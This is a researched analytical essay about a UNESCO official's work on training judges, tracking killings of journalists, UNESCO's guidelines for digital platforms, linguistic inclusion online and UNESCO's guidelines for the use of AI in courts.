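UNESCO's ten-year report relied partly on a survey in which participants described what they had learned and how they used it. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of the report, *10 Years of UNESCO's Judges' Initiative*, UNESCO acknowledged that it needed to keep better track of court decisions that followed international standards. It had compiled more than 2,700 cases in a database, but researchers can't tell from the rulings alone which ones the training influenced. They would need to compare judges' decisions before and after a course with those of similar judges who hadn't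 taken it.

Voluntary enrolment makes such a comparison difficult, because judges who sign up may already care more about free expression than their colleagues. Ricardo Pérez Manrique, a former president of Uruguay's Supreme Court who helped start the programme, saw open enrolment as a strength because any qualified person could join without a superior's favour. Two Paraguayan judges whom Orme interviewed, Pedro Mayor and Carlos Ortíz Barrios, wanted the training to be compulsory.

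Mayor also thought the Asunción course was too compressed and wanted fifteen days instead of five. UNESCO has responded by moving the material into judges' regular education. The region's judges' schools approved the manual in 2017, and UNESCO reported that Uruguay's school began a six-month programme with its materials in 2019. About 500 former students took a further online course on the internet and free expression that year. These steps address Mayor's complaint better than higher enrolment would.

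Political pressure is harder to deal with. UNESCO argues for training judges partly because they are more independent than other officials in many countries. This is least true where governments control the courts, which may be where reporters most need a fair judge. *UNESCO's Judges' Initiative* (2022), an article from within the organisation, treats judicial independence and legal knowledge as complementary, but a course can teach only the knowledge. Governments can also have their own reasons for taking part. Enrique Riera, who headed the council responsible for appointing Paraguay's judges when the programme began, told Orme that supporting it was "a political imperative". The government needed to convince a sceptical public that it was serious about judicial independence and access to information, and working with UNESCO helped its image.

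## Journalists' safety, digital platforms and artificial intelligence, from Paris

UNESCO's courses for judges help only when a case reaches court, and most killings of journalists never lead to a conviction. As section chief in Paris, Canela worked on the earlier stages as well, from recording killings to asking governments why the killers were still free. His work also covered online platforms, where much of the harassment of reporters now happens.

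### How UNESCO tracks killings

UNESCO's Director-General publicly condemns killings of journalists, and Canela used the number of these condemnations as the death toll. Each year, the Director-General also asks the governments concerned what their courts have done about the killings. In 2016 UNESCO wrote to 62 states and 40 replied, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Eight of those only acknowledged the letter or said they had passed it on, so UNESCO got concrete information from about half the governments it asked.

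The impunity rate is the share of killings that the courts have not resolved. UNESCO can't force a government to answer its requests, and a government whose own soldiers or officials may be responsible has little reason to. Even so, the requests give diplomats specific cases to raise.

UNESCO also coordinates the UN's 2012 plan of action on journalists' safety. Canela usually summarised its approach as prevention, protection and prosecution.

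### Advice to states

On 21 March 2022, Canela gave evidence by video to a human rights subcommittee of the House of Commons of Canada (2022). He said UNESCO had recorded 400 killings in four years, nine in ten of them unresolved.

The first number looks too high. *UNESCO considers protecting journalists from violence a priority*, an interview he gave the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina a year later, gives an average of 58 deaths a year from 2019 to 2021, or about 174 in total. If he meant 2018 to 2021, that leaves 226 for 2018, far more than the 86 in 2022 that UNESCO treated as a sharp rise. He was probably giving the total for a longer period.

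His main legal recommendation was to treat defamation as a civil matter instead of a crime. He told the subcommittee that 160 countries still had defamation laws, which made it possible to arrest journalists for what they published. He asked Canada to argue for this change abroad and to raise press freedom in the Universal Periodic Review, in which the UN Human Rights Council examines each country's record. He also recommended a legal panel's proposals for special visas and consular help for journalists in danger.

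One member asked whether publicity or quiet diplomacy works better for political prisoners. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, Canela said he had seen both succeed and knew of no fixed criteria for choosing between them. He said governments therefore needed constant monitoring to judge each case, which is sensible but gives officials little help in deciding what to do.

The other witness, Clayton Weimers of Reporters Without Borders, was less satisfied with the existing system because, he said, governments had written protections for journalists into international law but nobody could enforce them. He wanted a UN special envoy to monitor abuses and follow up on them. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Canela put more weight on independent national courts and prosecutors, with regional human rights courts and the International Criminal Court as backups.

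Courts can issue binding judgments, which an envoy probably couldn't. But cases can take years, and where the government controls the judges, an envoy could at least draw attention to a case. Canada could have supported both proposals.

### The "perfect storm"

Canela told the Canadians that a "perfect storm" was undermining press freedom, meaning that problems which had been separate before the pandemic had come together. He used the phrase again in New York on 2 May 2023, in a briefing recorded in UNifeed's *UN / Safety of Journalists* (2023). This time the problems he listed included killings, arbitrary detention, online harassment, misuse of the courts and the news industry's financial troubles.

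These problems might make one another worse. A newspaper that has lost its advertising can't easily pay a lawyer when a politician sues, and a freelancer who receives threats has no employer to provide security. The phrase works better as a description than as an explanation, because the briefing listed the problems without measuring how much each contributes.

Some of his statistics need careful interpretation. He said 85% of the world's population had experienced a decline in freedom of expression over five years. In Canada, he had described it as a decline in press freedom over four years. The figure presumably counts everyone in a country where conditions worsened, so a few populous countries can account for much of it. He also said 73% of the women journalists UNESCO had interviewed reported online harassment. Women who had been harassed may have been more willing to take part, so the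 rate among all women journalists could be lower.

Canela's view that these attacks are a public concern follows from his earlier argument about access to information. He said in New York that a journalist's murder ends the victim's freedom of expression and also takes away the whole community's freedom of information. A state therefore owes an investigation to its citizens as well as to the victim's family.

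In April 2024 Canela expressed concern about a "significant increase" in attacks on reporters who cover the environment, according to Prensa Latina's *UNESCO calls to protect of journalists on environmental issues*. UNESCO had chosen the subject for that year's World Press Freedom Day, and Canela wanted judges and prosecutors at its conference in Santiago to discuss impunity with the people affected. UNESCO counted 749 attacks on environmental journalists from 2009 to 2023, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The average was about 50 a year, with a sharp rise towards the end of the period.

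### The latest figures

The last biennial report of Canela's time as chief came out in November 2024. It found that about 85% of the more than 1,700 killings of journalists since 2006 had gone unpunished, according to UN Geneva's *85 per cent of journalist killings go unpunished* (2024).

UNESCO's newest figures date from November 2026 and cover 2024, Canela's last year as chief, and 2025. In those two years 189 journalists and other media workers died, 20% more than in the previous two, according to Global Issues' *Six in seven journalist murders go unpunished, UNESCO reports* (2026). Of these, 127 died in conflict zones, and drones killed 50. Impunity rose to 86%, its first increase in more than a decade.

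Outside conflict zones, impunity fell from 94% in 2012 to 77%. UNESCO credits governments that invested in investigations and protection. That is plausible, but the two rates alone don't show what caused the fall or how much Canela's section contributed. New wars can also raise the overall rate quickly, because courts have had little time to reach verdicts on recent killings. Global Issues gives 85 deaths outside conflict zones, but its other totals, 189 deaths overall and 127 in conflict zones, leave only 62.

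The death toll is probably too low as well. UNESCO recorded 30 killings in the State of Palestine in one of the two years and 32 in the other. UN News (2026) reported in May that the UN's human rights office had verified nearly 300 in Gaza since October 2023. The longer period explains part of the gap, but the two bodies probably also differ in whom they count and what proof they require.

### The platform guidelines

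In Canada, Canela complained that internet companies were so secretive about online abuse that governments lacked the data to design policies against it. UNESCO's platform guidelines were an attempt to address this and the wider problem of who should decide what stays online.

UNESCO discussed a draft at its Internet for Trust conference in Paris in February 2023 and published the final text that November. Canela told Nepali Times that the consultation had lasted almost two years and drawn 10,000 comments from 134 countries. *Relatório de Viagem* (Evangelista, 2023), a report for Brazil's internet steering committee, lists the Director-General and the head of the communication sector as UNESCO's speakers at the conference. Canela's role in the drafting is unclear, but he explained and defended the final text in public.

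By his account, companies should:

- assess how their services affect human rights, including the risks around major elections, and consult the people concerned
- disclose how their automated tools work and apply the same moderation rules to everyone
- keep political advertisements in a public library that shows who paid for them and whom they targeted
- give users ways to control what they see and to report abuse
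- remove posts or suspend accounts only as a last resort, in the most serious cases

The guidelines say governments should restrict speech only when the restriction meets the three-part test, and should leave oversight to independent regulators, with review by the courts. They do not call for a government department to moderate content. They also say a platform should not be liable when it acts in good faith and with due diligence to find and remove illegal material.

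Canela argued that the existing arrangements were failing because companies operated without enough transparency or accountability, and many governments were writing new rules that neglected human rights. He wanted to widen freedom of expression by improving the companies' procedures, so that officials would have less need to rule on individual posts.

If a platform's software wrongly hides a candidate's posts a week before a vote, under these procedures the company should already have checked its tools for that risk, and the candidate should have a way to complain. No official needs to decide whether the posts are true. The case is harder when the platform has correctly applied its own rules but the candidate thinks the rules are unfair.

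### Cover for censorship

The Nepali Times interviewer asked whether governments could use "social harmony" as an excuse to ban platforms. The question raises a broader concern. A government that wants to silence critics can quote the parts of a UN document which accept that platforms spread hatred and disinformation and that states may regulate them. It can ignore the safeguards, since the guidelines are not binding. It can also call a regulator independent while choosing all its members. Companies that fear losing their protection from liability may remove lawful posts even without a government order.

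Canela's own evidence supports this argument. If 160 countries still have the kind of defamation law he wanted repealed, many of the governments UNESCO advises already misuse the law against speech or could easily do so.

He replied that any ban must be proportionate, rest on evidence and be open to challenge in court, and that the government must first consider milder measures. He said a ban might qualify if a platform systematically violates human rights standards despite warnings and sanctions, or if it engages in exploitative practices, such as enabling human trafficking or the distribution of child sexual abuse material.

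This answers the charge that the guidelines endorse censorship, but not the worry about selective use. The second situation is also loosely defined. Criminals use almost every large platform, so "facilitating" would have to mean much more than failing to catch them all. Canela also spoke of harm that outweighs a platform's benefits, which is easier to claim than necessity. A government could find that a service does more harm than good without showing that a fine or a targeted order would fail.

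In September 2025 the government of Nepal, where Canela had met members of parliament, blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. It restored access within days, after deadly protests. Failure to register fits neither of his situations, and a total block was plainly disproportionate. The government was enforcing its own registration rules, so the episode isn't evidence that the guidelines encouraged the block, but it does show that advice to legislators can do little to restrain ministers.

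UNESCO's plan for putting the guidelines into practice relies on what Canela called a "network of networks", through which regulators and civil society groups in different countries develop common standards. He presented it as a response to the largest companies being based outside most of the countries where their content does harm. A small country's regulator has more influence if others make the same demand. But the network also raises the censorship concern again, because it could help a captured regulator look respectable.

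### The business model

The second objection is that the guidelines regulate too little. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, argued at an event before the Paris conference that the platforms have too much economic power for any proposed regulatory principle to control. In her view, turning people into commodities can't be regulated and has to be abolished.

The argument starts from the fact that platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and reveal more about themselves. Software that ranks posts by how well they hold attention may favour outrage and falsehood, because both hold it well. A transparency report describes this incentive but does not remove it, and moderators are left to take down material that the ranking system has already spread. Market power makes this worse, because users who dislike a service may have nowhere else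 to find their friends or customers.

Evangelista noted that speakers in Paris largely agreed the business model was a key cause of disinformation. Yet the draft recommendations to UNESCO did not seem to deal directly with economic regulation, which he suggested might be outside UNESCO's remit.

That defence is only partly convincing. UNESCO has no power to break up companies, but it already gives advice on moderation without having the power to moderate posts. Its media development indicators, which Canela had presented in Brazil, included diversity of ownership, and he had concluded from the 2007 newspaper survey that limits on cross-ownership help. A similar concern about platforms would have fitted his earlier work, especially since his "perfect storm" included the news industry's loss of income.

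The advertising library partly meets the objection, since it shows who pays to reach whom. Canela also wanted companies to track how they earn money from political posts. These measures could give a competition authority useful evidence, but the authority would need powers from its own parliament to act on it.

### Digital inclusion and languages

Since January 2025, Canela's work has focused more on who has access to the internet. Governments created UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP) in 2001, and it has six priorities: information for development, information literacy, preservation, ethics, accessibility and multilingualism online. By 2025 it had six working groups with more than 100 experts, and governments had set up 24 national committees.

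In a video message to a European internet governance meeting that May, Canela described UNESCO as an "honest broker" between governments and outside experts, according to a machine-generated transcript from Digital Watch. He said participants could "agree to disagree" as long as they produced something useful. He also promoted UNESCO's indicators for assessing a country's internet policy, much as he had promoted its media indicators in Brazil.

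In the same message, Canela introduced an IFAP paper on quantum technology and asked for comments. Its co-author Shamira Ahmed told the meeting that quantum computers might break existing encryption and expose private data, and warned that a few countries could gain most of the benefits. Canela endorsed the paper's human rights approach but left the technical arguments to her.

His 2026 address to the Yerevan conference was about "universal acceptance", the principle that software should handle web and email addresses in every script. An online form may, for example, reject an email address in Armenian letters as invalid. UNESCO promotes the principle with ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Canela called linguistic diversity essential to inclusive knowledge societies, Internet Society NGO reported. Fixing forms and email systems is a modest technical job, but it doesn't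 create anything to read in the user's language. Motorola and Lenovo have worked with UNESCO on another part of the problem, adding endangered languages such as Kaingang and Cherokee to smartphones.

### Artificial intelligence

As director, Canela spoke most directly about AI in the Yerevan address. Internet Society NGO paraphrased him as saying that special attention was being given to "inclusive language technologies, artificial intelligence and the digitization of low-resource ...". Low-resource languages have little digital text or speech from which to build such tools. In the May 2025 message, he spoke of the need to "leverage the opportunities" and "mitigate the risks" in the information system but did not name AI. Neither address deals with AI safety or catastrophic risk.

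In September 2026 UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, said the organisation could be a "moderator" in the global debate on AI, according to Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026). UNESCO and ITU had launched a joint programme to train civil servants in AI that July. A speech given at the launch and published by ITU (2026) described AI as already present in hospitals, classrooms, borders and budgets. The subject falls within the digital transformation part of Canela's remit, though his role in the programme is unclear.

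Canela's part in UNESCO's guidelines on AI in courts is better established. He was still section chief when the draft by Gutiérrez (2024), a Colombian public policy scholar, listed him among UNESCO's reviewers. The credit doesn't show what changes he proposed or whether he agreed with every recommendation.

UNESCO scheduled the launch of the final guidelines, which contain 15 principles, for December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). The principles include human oversight, information security and auditability (the ability to check afterwards how a system was used). The guidelines cover a system's whole life, from purchase to evaluation, and leave each country to write its own rules, as CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains. For example, a judge who asks a chatbot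 for precedents in a defamation case would still have to check that the rulings exist and decide the case personally.

UNESCO based the guidelines on a survey of more than 500 judges and other court staff in 96 countries. *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, reports that about 44% used AI tools but only 9% had received training. In IGF's *Award Event 109 Guidelines for the use of AI Systems* (2024), UNESCO official Cedric Wachholz instead said that the 9% had received guidelines. Either way the gap is large, but with only about five respondents per country, the survey can't show how common AI is in any one court system.

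In May 2026, UNESCO and Oxford University offered judges and court staff a free online course on AI and the rule of law, according to YÖK (2026), Turkey's higher education council. The course follows the model of the earlier free-expression courses, including their open enrolment.
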